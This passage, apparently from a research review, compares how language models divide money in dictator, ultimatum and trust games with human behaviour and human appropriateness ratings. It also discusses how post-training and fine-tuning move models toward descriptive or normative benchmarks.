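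In the dictator game, people rate giving more than half as less appropriate than giving half, and few dictators do it. A model that gives more than half instead of half therefore moves away from both what people do and what they approve of. People might judge high offers in the ultimatum game differently, so scoring them properly would require ratings for that game.

Very generous models may also fail to win people's cooperation. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, found that models overcame this tendency when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically.

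### Whether models respond to the threat of rejection

A proposer who understands the ultimatum game should offer at least as much as in the dictator game, because the responder can reject the offer. Polachek and colleagues tested this with ten models and five sums, from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Each model gave 3,000 answers, half as a dictator and half as a proposer. The researchers told the models to answer as if they were human. They also urged proposers to offer as little as possible, as in the original text of the Indian experiment.

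The table shows simple averages over the four sums that the Indian villagers also divided. The last column compares the models' ultimatum offers with the villagers' at each sum.

| Model | As dictator | As ultimatum proposer | Compared with the villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% | Always higher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% | Always higher |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% | Always higher |
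| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% | Always higher |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 29% | Mixed |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% | Mixed |
| Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% | Mixed |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% | Mixed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | Always lower |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% | Always lower |

The villagers offered 19% overall, or 17% if each sum is weighted equally, as in the models' averages. Four models were consistently more generous than the villagers, two were consistently less generous, and the other four were more or less generous depending on the stakes. The model identifiers that Polachek and colleagues list suggest that "Opus 4.1" was actually Opus 4.5 and "GPT-5.1" was GPT-5.

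Five models offered no more, on average, when the other player could reject the offer than when they could not. The difference was small for Sonnet 4.5 and changed direction with the stakes. It was large for GPT-4, which offered 49% as a dictator and 23% as a proposer. Polachek and colleagues interpret this pattern as a failure of strategic reasoning. Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported a similar result in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, where GPT-3.5's advice in the two games did not respond to strategic risk.

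The instructions might also be responsible. Both versions recommend low offers, but the ultimatum version argues for them at greater length, explaining why a responder should accept any positive amount. A model that is easily persuaded could therefore offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understands the threat of rejection. Polachek and colleagues had no human dictators who read the same text, so the dictator column has no proper human benchmark and we can't tell whether people would react in the same way.

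### How role and wording change generosity

In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, Mistral Small 3.1 as an adviser recommended an offer of about 1%, but as Player A it offered about 44%. The difference was slightly larger for Llama 4 Scout. But only the adviser prompt included a reminder that Player A's objective was to get as many points as possible, so the models may have responded to this goal rather than to the role. Given the same reminder, a human adviser would probably recommend a low offer too.

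Araujo and Uhlig's prompts did not explicitly tell the models to maximise earnings, but four of the six still offered less on average when they advised a human than when they played for themselves. Llama 3.3 changed the most, with its offer of about 92% to another AI falling to about 20% when it became an adviser. A version of the analysis that lets the effects of role, stakes and opponent depend on each other puts its offer as an adviser at about 7%.

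Repeating one instruction can change how much a model offers in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues began their prompt by telling the model to respond as a human, then tested repeating that instruction at the end. In their regressions, the repetition raised offers by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4, but lowered them by about 7 for Sonnet 4.5. With the repeated instruction, Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 answers, whatever the stakes.

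Different instructions may also explain why experiments get different results from the same model. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28% as a dictator in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, but almost nothing when Polachek and colleagues recommended the minimum in their instructions. GPT-4o gave close to half in both experiments, so its preference for equal splits seems less sensitive to wording.

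Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as other transactions with the same payoffs. In one version, a currency trader may offer a buyer a discount, but can sell at the full market price if the buyer refuses. Here, both Llama 4 models offered no discount. In another, a user returning from Japan asks what discount to give an acquaintance who wants to buy the leftover yen. Phi 4 still recommended about 53%.

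Cook and colleagues see the lower offers as evidence that the models' fairness is fragile. It is fragile in the sense that it changes when the same payoffs are described differently, but people's behaviour would probably change too, since few people think a currency trader should sell at half price. Cook and colleagues had no human data on the disguised games.

### Giving a model a human identity

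Telling a model to be a particular person might make its behaviour more human than its default. Ma tried this with ten models. Each played 10,000 dictator games, taking on a new persona in every game with a random age, income, occupation, personality type and other traits. Ma also varied the stakes, whether the recipient was a friend or a stranger, and whether the dictator could take money. Ma analysed only the answers with correct arithmetic, which made up 96% of GPT-4o's answers but only 5% of the smallest Qwen model's.

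Most of the models gave either nothing or half. People often do too, but about 40% of them give some other amount short of everything, which the models rarely did. The personas also had inconsistent effects. Ma compared the models with human studies on 12 factors where those studies agree on the direction of the effect, such as whether women give more than men. Llama 3.1 405B matched people best, with effects in the same direction on 10 factors, while GPT-4o matched on only two. GPT-4o gave more to a stranger it would meet afterwards and less when it could take money. Its giving did not detectably change with the persona's age, education, sex, marital status or personality type.

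Cook and colleagues got a similar result with 60 detailed personas. The assigned persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6% for any of the other six models analysed. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45% and defended the offer in an accountant's language.

Personas that directly describe how selfish someone is have a much stronger effect. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard played trust games, in which one player sends points that triple on the way to a second player, who can return some. Telling a chatbot to play as a selfish or unselfish person changed its choices more than switching to a different chatbot did. ChatGPT-4 showed more trust and reciprocity than the human players when it had no persona, but all three chatbots showed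 less than the humans when given a selfish one. The chatbots were from late 2023 and early 2024, and the 82 human players were all women, but the experiment shows that changing the prompt can be enough to reverse a comparison with people.

### How generous models expect people to be

In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023) gave GPT-4 the instructions from 108 dictator experiments in 12 countries and asked it to estimate how 1,000 people in the relevant country would choose. In the 94 standard games, it predicted an average gift of 42.4%, while people gave 30.6%. It overestimated generosity in 74 of those games.

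For 41 of the standard games, Capraro and colleagues could compare the predictions with the full distribution of gifts:

| Gift | GPT-4's prediction | People |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Half | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| Everything | 21.6% | 8.5% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted peaks at giving nothing, half and everything, but misjudged their sizes. It predicted too few equal splits and far too many people giving everything away.

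The error was larger when dictators could also take money. GPT-4 predicted an average gift of about 18%, but people on average took about 17%. It correctly predicted that positive gifts and equal splits become less common in these games. In another set of games, where dictators could transfer only everything or nothing, describing the selfish choice as stealing made people more generous. GPT-4 predicted that effect but again greatly overestimated how generous people would be overall.

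These errors matter for interpreting GPT-4's own choices. If a model gives generously because it imitates what it predicts people do, correcting its predictions might make it less generous, whereas the correction might change nothing if the model is following a norm. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by telling the model the true distribution of gifts before it chooses. Ma notes that later work by Capraro's team found the same optimism in GPT-4o, but newer models may predict better.

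### What "fairer than people" can mean

Saying that a model is fairer than people can mean three different things. One is that the model splits the money equally more often. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, GPT-4o gave half in 99% of its dictator games, compared with about 17% of people in Engel's data. A model that always gives half in a $10 game is doing what people approve of, so it gets the highest possible appropriateness score. But its average gift is $2.20 higher than people's, so its descriptive distance from them is at least $2.20.

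Another finding is that the model offers more than half. An average can conceal this, since equal numbers of $2 and $8 gifts average $5, the same as equal splits. On Krupka and Weber's ratings, though, the mixture scores only −0.06. A report that a model is "more generous" should therefore give the share of offers above half separately from the share of equal splits.

A model can be generous in one role or with one prompt but not in others. If we score Mistral Small 3.1's offers as gifts in the standard dictator game, its usual advice to give nothing gets −0.80 and its equal split as Player A gets 0.87, so an average of the two would not describe its behaviour in either role.

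## What people expect when an AI divides the money

The norm profiles so far come from people judging other people. People may hold a language model to a different standard when it divides money on someone's behalf. If so, a model could score well on Krupka and Weber's ratings and still do things that people object to in a machine.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) tested this in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, using two preregistered Krupka–Weber studies with representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States.

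### A language model as dictator

The British study mentioned earlier compared two cases, one in which a person divides £10 and one in which a language model divides it on a person's behalf. The results cover 1,153 raters, about half of whom judged each case.

The most appropriate gift was £5 in both groups, although Niszczota and Antoniou had expected it to be larger for the model. But raters judged eight of the eleven gifts significantly less appropriate when the model made them.

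| Gift | Person decides | Model decides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | −0.75 | −0.85 | −0.10 |
| £1 | −0.62 | −0.75 | −0.13 |
| £2 | −0.42 | −0.59 | −0.17 |
| £3 | −0.15 | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| £4 | 0.18 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| £5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | −0.20 |
| £6 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| £7 | 0.37 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| £8 | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| £9 | 0.17 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| £10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | +0.07 |

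The differences for the last three gifts could be due to chance. The paper's table of differences misprints the figure for a gift of nothing as −0.010. The confidence interval beside it and a later table both show that the correct figure is −0.10.

The ratings fell more for gifts below half than for gifts above half, but the largest drops were for £4 and £5, not the most selfish gifts. Giving nothing already had a rating near the bottom of the scale, so that rating had less room to fall.

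### A different best action, or a lower profile

If the norm is the action with the highest rating, people apply the same norm to models as to each other. A benchmark that only checks whether a model chooses the highest-rated action can therefore use the human ratings.

The appropriateness score does change, because it uses the whole profile. A model that always gives £5 scores 0.78 on the ratings for a person and 0.58 on the ratings for a model. One that always gives £4 drops from 0.18 (mildly appropriate) to −0.03 (neutral). This matters for a model like o1, which gave 42% on average in one of the experiments described earlier.

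The part of the drop that is the same for every gift has no practical effect. If raters marked every gift down by 0.2, every model's score would fall by 0.2 and the models' ranking would stay the same. Krupka and Weber's formula would also predict the same choices, because it depends only on the differences between options.

Rescaling each profile so that the worst gift scores 0 and the best scores 1 removes a uniform drop. A £4 gift then scores 0.61 for a person and 0.57 for a model, so most of its apparent fall disappears. Giving away all £10 scores 0.58 for a person and 0.73 for a model. The main remaining difference is that very generous gifts compare better with an equal split when a model makes them.

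Lower ratings for selfish choices also don't necessarily make a fair choice more attractive. In Krupka and Weber's bully game, the ratings for selfish choices fell by similar amounts, but the rating for the equal split rose slightly, and equal splits became about twice as common. In the British study, the rating for the equal split fell too, by twice as much as the rating for giving nothing. If each pound is worth 1, an agent prefers an equal split to keeping everything when its norm weight exceeds 5/1.53, or 3.27, using the ratings for a person, and 5/1.43, or 3.50, using the ratings for a model. An agent that followed the norm for models would therefore be slightly more willing to keep everything.

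Scores from one profile cannot be compared with scores from the other. A model that always gives half would score 0.58, while a person who does the same would score 0.78.

### A language model in the ultimatum game

In the American study, 1,505 people rated how appropriate it is for the responder in a $10 ultimatum game to reject each possible offer. In one version both players were people. In the others, a model made the offer for the proposer or decided for the responder whether to accept it. The table shows the average ratings for rejecting some of the offers.

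| Offer | Two people | Model makes the offer | Model responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| $2 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| $5 | −0.36 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| $8 | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.54 |
| $10 | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.59 |

Raters did not detectably distinguish between a model that rejects an offer on somebody's behalf and a person who rejects it. The human profile therefore seems usable for a model in the responder's role.

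Overall, raters found rejection more appropriate when the model made the offer, but the differences were significant only for offers of $6 or more. Even for those offers, raters still considered rejection inappropriate, but less so. Most people still think one should accept $8 from a model.

Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people want a model to be neither stingy when it alone decides nor too generous with its user's money. The evidence that people object to too much generosity is indirect, because the American raters judged rejections rather than offers. Rejecting an $8 offer also costs the user the remaining $2, so it doesn't protect the user's money. In the British study, where raters judged generous gifts directly, a model and a person got about the same ratings for gifts of £8 or more.

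Alternatively, raters may have been less sure what others would say about an offer from a model. Averages move towards zero when raters disagree more, and in this version the positive ratings fell a little while the negative ones rose. The full distribution of answers would show whether raters disagreed more.

Another puzzle is that people consider a low offer less appropriate from a model than from a person, yet don't consider rejecting it more appropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people don't want to punish the person who delegated the decision. But the two findings come from different games and different countries, so this explanation needs to be tested within one sample.

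### What else the ratings may capture

The lower ratings in the British study may reflect an objection to delegating the decision at all, rather than a norm about how models should divide money. Someone who thinks a person should make this choice themselves might mark down even an equal split, and the rating for an equal split did fall by 0.20. Niszczota and Gruetzner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, note that earlier research found negative attitudes towards people who use AI.

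The study can't separate the effect of delegation from the effect of using a language model, because a person decides in one condition and delegates the decision to a language model in the other. A third condition, in which the person delegates to another human, would show how much of the drop comes from delegation itself.

Some evidence suggests that people don't object to delegation in general. American raters did not mind a model rejecting offers for somebody. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), participants rated openly delegating a decision to ChatGPT at 2.48 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 was neutral. But many of them had just had the chance to delegate themselves, which may have made them more lenient. People could also accept delegation in general and still object to delegating a decision about how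 much to give. Niszczota and Antoniou asked the American raters whether it is appropriate for a model to make these decisions, but they don't report the answers. An easy next step would be to check whether raters who said yes gave different ratings from those who said no.

A more basic problem is that the British instructions are unclear about who gets the money. The model "will receive £10" and keeps whatever it doesn't give away, and the list of options shows the model's share rather than the user's. A rater who took this literally would think that any money the model keeps is wasted, so the best choice is to give everything to the human recipient. This reading fits the results rather well. Support fell for the equal split but not for giving everything, and nearly twice as many people considered giving everything the most appropriate choice for a model as for a person. The American instructions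 avoid the problem by listing what each human participant would receive.

General distrust may have contributed too. Of the British participants, 54% said they trust language models less than humans to make accurate decisions, and another 9% said they don't trust them at all. Raters also earn the bonus by guessing what others think of AI, so the ratings could exaggerate disapproval if people overestimate how much others dislike it. Asking for personal opinions as well, as Bašić and Verrina did, would show whether they do.

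The British ratings are evidence that people judge models differently, but for now they are weaker evidence of exactly how each gift by a model should score. A researcher who needs a profile for a model should collect new ratings, with instructions that make clear whom the model acts for and who keeps the money.

### How people treat models in games

People's behaviour towards models also indicates what they expect. In the main experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, 2,905 participants played five games with another person, whose decisions ChatGPT might make. That person received the resulting payoff either way. When participants knew whether the person or ChatGPT had decided, they were less cooperative towards ChatGPT in every game.

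| Decision | Other person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Average ultimatum offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest ultimatum offer they would accept, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Trusted the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |

The lowest acceptable offer rose by only half a percent of the sum, which fits the American raters' view that a low offer from a model doesn't deserve more punishment than one from a person.

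Participants may have offered ChatGPT less for strategic reasons, expecting a machine to accept lower offers than a person would, as ChatGPT did. But they also said that they cared less about equality when ChatGPT decided for the other person, so both strategy and a weaker concern for equality may have lowered their offers. Participants answered for a human and for ChatGPT side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

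When participants didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they played much as they did with people, although they expected others to delegate often.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three Americans divided 12 points, and any two could agree on a split without the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all 2,234 participants were human, and none of them knew their own label. In mixed groups, participants labelled as AI earned about 18% less. Most of the gap came from smaller shares in the agreements they joined, and the rest from being left out more often.

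Some participants read that the AI players were independent agents, while others read that the AI players were deciding for people. The gap was £0.16 per round in the first case and £0.15 in the second. The experiment can't rule out a modest difference between the two, but there was little sign that people treat an AI better when it is deciding for a person. People who delegate to an AI may therefore bear the cost of the gap.

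Together with the British ratings, these results suggest that people demand at least as much fairness from a model as from a person, but offer it less in return. Data from games between people may therefore be a poor guide to how people will treat a user's AI agent. If a benchmark depends on how human opponents respond, those opponents should know they are facing a model whenever they would know it in practice.

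These reactions also differ between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 in the United States in a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma. The Japanese participants cooperated as much with AI agents as with humans, while the Americans cooperated less with AI. Ratings from Britain and the United States may therefore not carry over to Japan.

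### What people think a model will do

What people think a model should do is separate from what they predict it will do. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, studied predictions in a guessing game. Three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If all three reason fully, they choose zero, because if they all guessed the same higher number, each would have a reason to guess lower.

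The 72 students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the models. Of the eleven who chose zero against the models, six said the models would reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

The students were wrong about the models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 (both now very old), which both chose 50. The mistake didn't hurt their chances of winning, since any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. The students always played against the models after playing against people, so some of the change may have come from practice. When the one session in which this version of the human game came first was excluded, the difference in averages shrank to 4.1 and was no longer significant.

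The guessing game doesn't involve dividing money, but people may have similar beliefs about models in games that do. Someone might predict that a model will make a coldly calculated offer and still think it should offer half.

### When people know that an AI will learn from them

Descriptive data have a related problem, because people may behave differently when they know an AI will learn from what they do. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 ultimatum offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. About half knew their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did.

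Participants may have done this to get better offers later. To test this, a second experiment with about 335 people had some participants train an AI that only other people would face. They too rejected more low offers than the control group, and about as many as those who expected to face the AI themselves. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same pattern across five experiments. Participants who had trained an AI also kept behaving differently in a later session, after learning that their answers would no longer train one.

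A researcher who records how often people reject low offers could thus get two different distributions, depending on whether the participants know what the data are for. The distribution from participants who don't know is still the correct measure of what people ordinarily do. But the difference suggests that at least some people don't want a machine to learn from their ordinary behaviour, which weakens the case for making that behaviour a model's target just because it is human.

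The 2023 experiments are limited evidence, because rejecting even a $3 offer cost participants at most 15 cents and nobody explained to them how the AI would learn. They may also have hoped that others would train a fair AI for them in return. More importantly, they were responders teaching an AI to make offers to people like themselves, and someone who wants fair offers from an AI may not want their own AI agent to give away half of their money. A researcher could test this by telling dictators that a model will copy their choices when it divides money for them, and seeing whether they give more or less than usual.

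## How training moves a model towards one benchmark

A base model is trained to predict what people wrote, while a post-trained model is also trained to give answers that raters approve of. We might therefore expect base models to be closer to the descriptive norm and post-trained models to the injunctive norm.

People's writing is only a rough guide to their behaviour. Much of the text about sharing money is advice, fiction or arguments about fairness. A base model may predict a small gift when the prompt reads like a laboratory report and an equal split when it reads like a children's story.

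### The reward-tilting formula

In a common form of feedback training, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers the raters prefer. They then adjust the language model so that it earns a high reward without moving too far from where it started. If an answer x has a reward r(x), a probability π0(x) before this training and a probability π(x) after it, the training tries to maximise

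Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π0(x)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the probabilities have moved, and β (unrelated to the β in the Fehr–Schmidt formula) sets the penalty for moving them. At the maximum, r(x) − β log(π(x)/π0(x)) has the same value for every answer, which gives

π*(x) ∝ π0(x) exp(r(x)/β).

The training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses this formula to explain why post-training might make a model a worse guide to human behaviour.

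Suppose a base model gives money exactly as the invented group did in the earlier example, and the reward for each gift is its rating in Krupka and Weber's norm profile. With β = 0.5, giving nothing gets a weight of 0.40 × exp(−0.80/0.5) = 0.081, and giving $5 gets 0.30 × exp(0.87/0.5) = 1.709. The weights of all five gifts add up to 2.036, so the share for giving nothing falls from 40% to 4%, and the share for giving $5 rises from 30% to 84%.

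| Gift | Before training | After training, β = 2 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | 27% | 4% |
| $2 | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| $3 | 10% | 9% | 4% |
| $4 | 10% | 11% | 6% |
| $5 | 30% | 46% | 84% |
| Appropriateness score | −0.11 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Descriptive distance | 0 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

The model improves on one benchmark and gets worse on the other. A lighter penalty (a smaller β) makes both changes larger.

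The formula also implies that training increases the norm weight, γ. In Krupka and Weber's model of partly random choice, γN(a) is part of an exponent, so multiplying an action's probability by exp(N(a)/β) adds 1/β to γ. For an agent with the weights that Krupka and Weber estimated, training with β = 0.5 would raise γ from 1.858 to 3.858. The agent would then give up $5.88 instead of $2.83 for one point of appropriateness.

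### Why a real reward differs from a norm profile

Real reward models score whole answers to all kinds of requests, and raters care about accuracy, clarity and tone as well as fairness. Raters aren't asked how appropriate it is to give a particular amount, such as $3. If a user wants to know how people usually divide $10, a good rater should prefer the accurate answer, that many people keep everything. The reward for an answer containing a selfish division therefore depends on what the user asked.

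Developers also train models on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the reward can come from a correct solution rather than anyone's approval. Models that reason before answering were less generous in the experiments described earlier. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. In their trust game, GPT-4o trusted the other player more than twice as often as people did. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, small reasoning models optimised for science and coding, almost never cooperated in any of the games except by accepting ultimatum offers.

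All three models are post-trained, but GPT-4o is more cooperative than people and the other two are close to payoff-maximising. So we can't tell which benchmark a model has moved towards just from knowing that it is post-trained.

### Predicting people before and after post-training

Shapira and colleagues carried out the largest direct comparison of base and post-trained models. They tested how well 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value with each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who knows a product's quality tries to convince a buyer over 20 rounds. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The other decisions came from ten-round versions of the prisoner's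 dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

The researchers gave each model the rules and everything that had happened up to the moment when a person had to decide. They looked up the probabilities it assigned to the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject", rather than having it write an answer, and rescaled them to add up to 1. If a model gave "accept" 54% and "reject" 36%, its prediction was 0.54/0.90, or a 60% chance of acceptance. They then calculated the correlation between these predictions and what people did. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

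| Decisions predicted | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes | 81 | 13 |
| First round of bargaining only | 32 | 61 |
| First round of persuasion only | 23 | 30 |
| First round of negotiation only | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

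Across the four kinds of multi-round games, base models won 213 comparisons and post-trained models won 22. Post-trained models did better when there was no history to take into account. They won in all 12 types of one-shot game, a set of 2,416 games in which two players each choose once between two options. They also won on 1,001 choices between lotteries, which involve no other player. In the first rounds of the multi-round games, their lead was clear only in bargaining. The other two results were close to even and could be due to chance.

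Shapira and colleagues argue that raters reward cooperative and fair answers, while people in long games bluff, retaliate and respond to how the other player has treated them. In one-shot games, people's choices are closer to game-theoretic recommendations, and post-trained models predict those choices better. If post-training had simply damaged the models, they should have predicted one-shot choices worse too.

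The base models' advantage doesn't depend on the format of the prompt. They won about five times as often as post-trained models, whether both were given plain text or the chat format that only post-trained models are trained on. The advantage also held when the prompt explicitly asked for a prediction of what a participant decided, with base models winning 105 comparisons to 3 in bargaining and negotiation.

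The size of the advantage is less certain. The researchers excluded pairs in which either model put too little probability on valid answers or neither predicted people even moderately well, which left 235 of 480 comparisons. Without these exclusions, base models still do better in 380 of the 480. The pairs are also not independent, since 32 of the 120 come from the Qwen family.

The base models did not predict people especially well either. The better of the two models reached a correlation of 0.5 in only four of the 480 comparisons, all of them in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes. Some of this error is unavoidable, because two people in the same situation may decide differently. But some post-trained models did very badly. In the bargaining game, Llama 3 70B's correlation was 0.35 before post-training and −0.36 after it, so the post-trained model tended to assign a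 higher probability to acceptance where people accepted less often.

### What these comparisons say about the two benchmarks

Shapira and colleagues tested how well models predict people's choices rather than how the models play, and the two can differ. They note that a model playing the theoretically correct strategy would predict people poorly. Their measure is also a correlation rather than a descriptive distance. It would be unaffected if a model overestimated the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points in every situation, although the model's distribution of choices would be wrong.

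The people in the multi-round games all played against language models. Those in the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games were not told this, and those in the other two games knew only that it was possible. Their attitudes to AI are therefore less likely to have affected their decisions, but they were still responding to a model's offers and messages, and a game between two people might have gone differently.

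The larger problem is the use of the word "normative" when nobody rated how appropriate the choices in these games were. For the one-shot games, the researchers instead measured closeness to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own. The post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with it.

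This is the payoff-maximising sense of "normative", which can be the opposite of the injunctive sense. In a dictator game between players who care only about money, the equilibrium is to give nothing, which Krupka and Weber's raters scored at −0.80. Moving towards equilibrium there would mean moving away from what people approve of. The results are therefore good evidence that post-training creates a gap between models and human behaviour in long interactions, but much weaker evidence that it pulls models towards injunctive norms.

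The dictator game itself would allow a more direct test. Rearranging the reward-tilting formula gives

log(π*(a)/π0(a)) = r(a)/β + a constant.

A researcher could sample gifts from a base model and its post-trained version, calculate this logarithm for every gift and plot it against N(a). The points should rise from left to right if post-training rewards what people approve of, and fall if it rewards selfish play. The method requires a prompt that both models can follow, and it works only for gifts that both sometimes make.

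### A pull towards the ideal in base models

Even without feedback training, a model's answers can lean towards an ideal. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, showed this with "glubbing", a hobby invented so that GPT-4 would have no real-world facts to draw on. The model read a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, which averaged about 45, with a grade beside each number. Asked to pick a sample number, it picked 36.5 on average when the fewest hours got the highest grades, and 46.7 when the most hours did. Asked for the average, it gave about 45 in both cases, so it had not misread the list.

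The researchers then asked 14 models about 500 real quantities, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. Each model gave the average, the ideal and a sample in separate conversations. If samples varied only by chance, about half should fall on the ideal side of the average. For GPT-4, 68% did. The table shows the five pairs of models that include a base version.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
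|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 78% |

The pull was already present in the base models, except perhaps the smallest, and was stronger after post-training in every pair. It also tended to be stronger in larger models. A base model is therefore not a neutral record of what people do, and the two stages of training differ only in degree.

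The ideal here is the model's own stated ideal, which may differ from what people approve of. Sivaprasad and colleagues compared how far models' and people's samples shifted towards their own ideals and found no correlation (−0.02). They conclude that models and people have different values. But the correlation compares the sizes of the shifts, not the ideals, so models and people could agree on what is ideal and still shift towards it by different amounts. In the dictator game, comparing a model's ideal gift with the human norm profile would show whether the model's ideal matches what people approve of.

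### Training on human choices

If general training doesn't reliably lead to either benchmark, developers can train a model on the one they want. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) aimed for the descriptive benchmark in *Centaur*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments, rewritten as text. The training counted only errors in predicting participants' choices, so the model wasn't trained to reproduce the instructions.

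Centaur's training left out a tenth of the participants in each experiment, who were kept for testing. Centaur gave the choices these people made a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training. It also predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models did, in all but one of the experiments where such a model was available for comparison.

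Centaur also reproduced some of the variety among people. In one learning task, some participants plan ahead, some mostly repeat whatever choice was just rewarded, and others do a bit of both. Centaur's simulated participants included all three types.

Centaur's training data did not yet regularly include economic games, though Binz and colleagues report that the model also predicted people well in an economic game experiment it had not seen. The participants came mostly from Western, educated and relatively rich populations, so even perfect imitation would give a descriptive norm for those populations only.

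Critics mainly dispute the claim that Centaur is a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The same method would probably fit any data with regular patterns, whether or not they came from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching human outputs doesn't show that a system thinks like a person, because a system that thinks differently could produce the same outputs.

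These objections matter less to someone who only wants to predict how people will divide money, since a model may do that well enough without explaining their behaviour. Without a mechanism, though, it is harder to know when the predictions will fail. Schröder and colleagues found that rewording moral scenarios changed Centaur's ratings much less than people's. They also summarise a critique by Bowers and colleagues, who argue that Centaur has not faced difficult tests and isn't bound by the limits of human cognition, so it can behave in ways no person would.

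### Training on a utility function

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to follow a formula rather than match human data. They trained two agents, each on 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. In one agent's examples, the choices maximised the player's own expected points. In the other agent's examples, they followed a rule inspired by Kant, which gives equal weight to the player's own expected points and the points it would earn if the other player used the same strategy.

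Each training example included a choice and the reasoning behind it. Suppose that each player gets 65 points if both cooperate and 25 if both betray, and that a player who betrays a cooperator gets 90. A selfish second player betrays a first player who has cooperated, because 90 is more than 65. The Kantian player also considers that everyone would get 65 points if all cooperated but only 25 if all betrayed.

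Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o remained highly cooperative and responded little to the payoffs, whether it was told to be selfish or to follow the Kantian rule. Fine-tuning had larger effects. The table compares the model's behaviour after fine-tuning with its original behaviour and the choices of 112 people.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated as first player | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
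| Returned cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trusted the other player | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Rewarded trust | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Proposed an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepted an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

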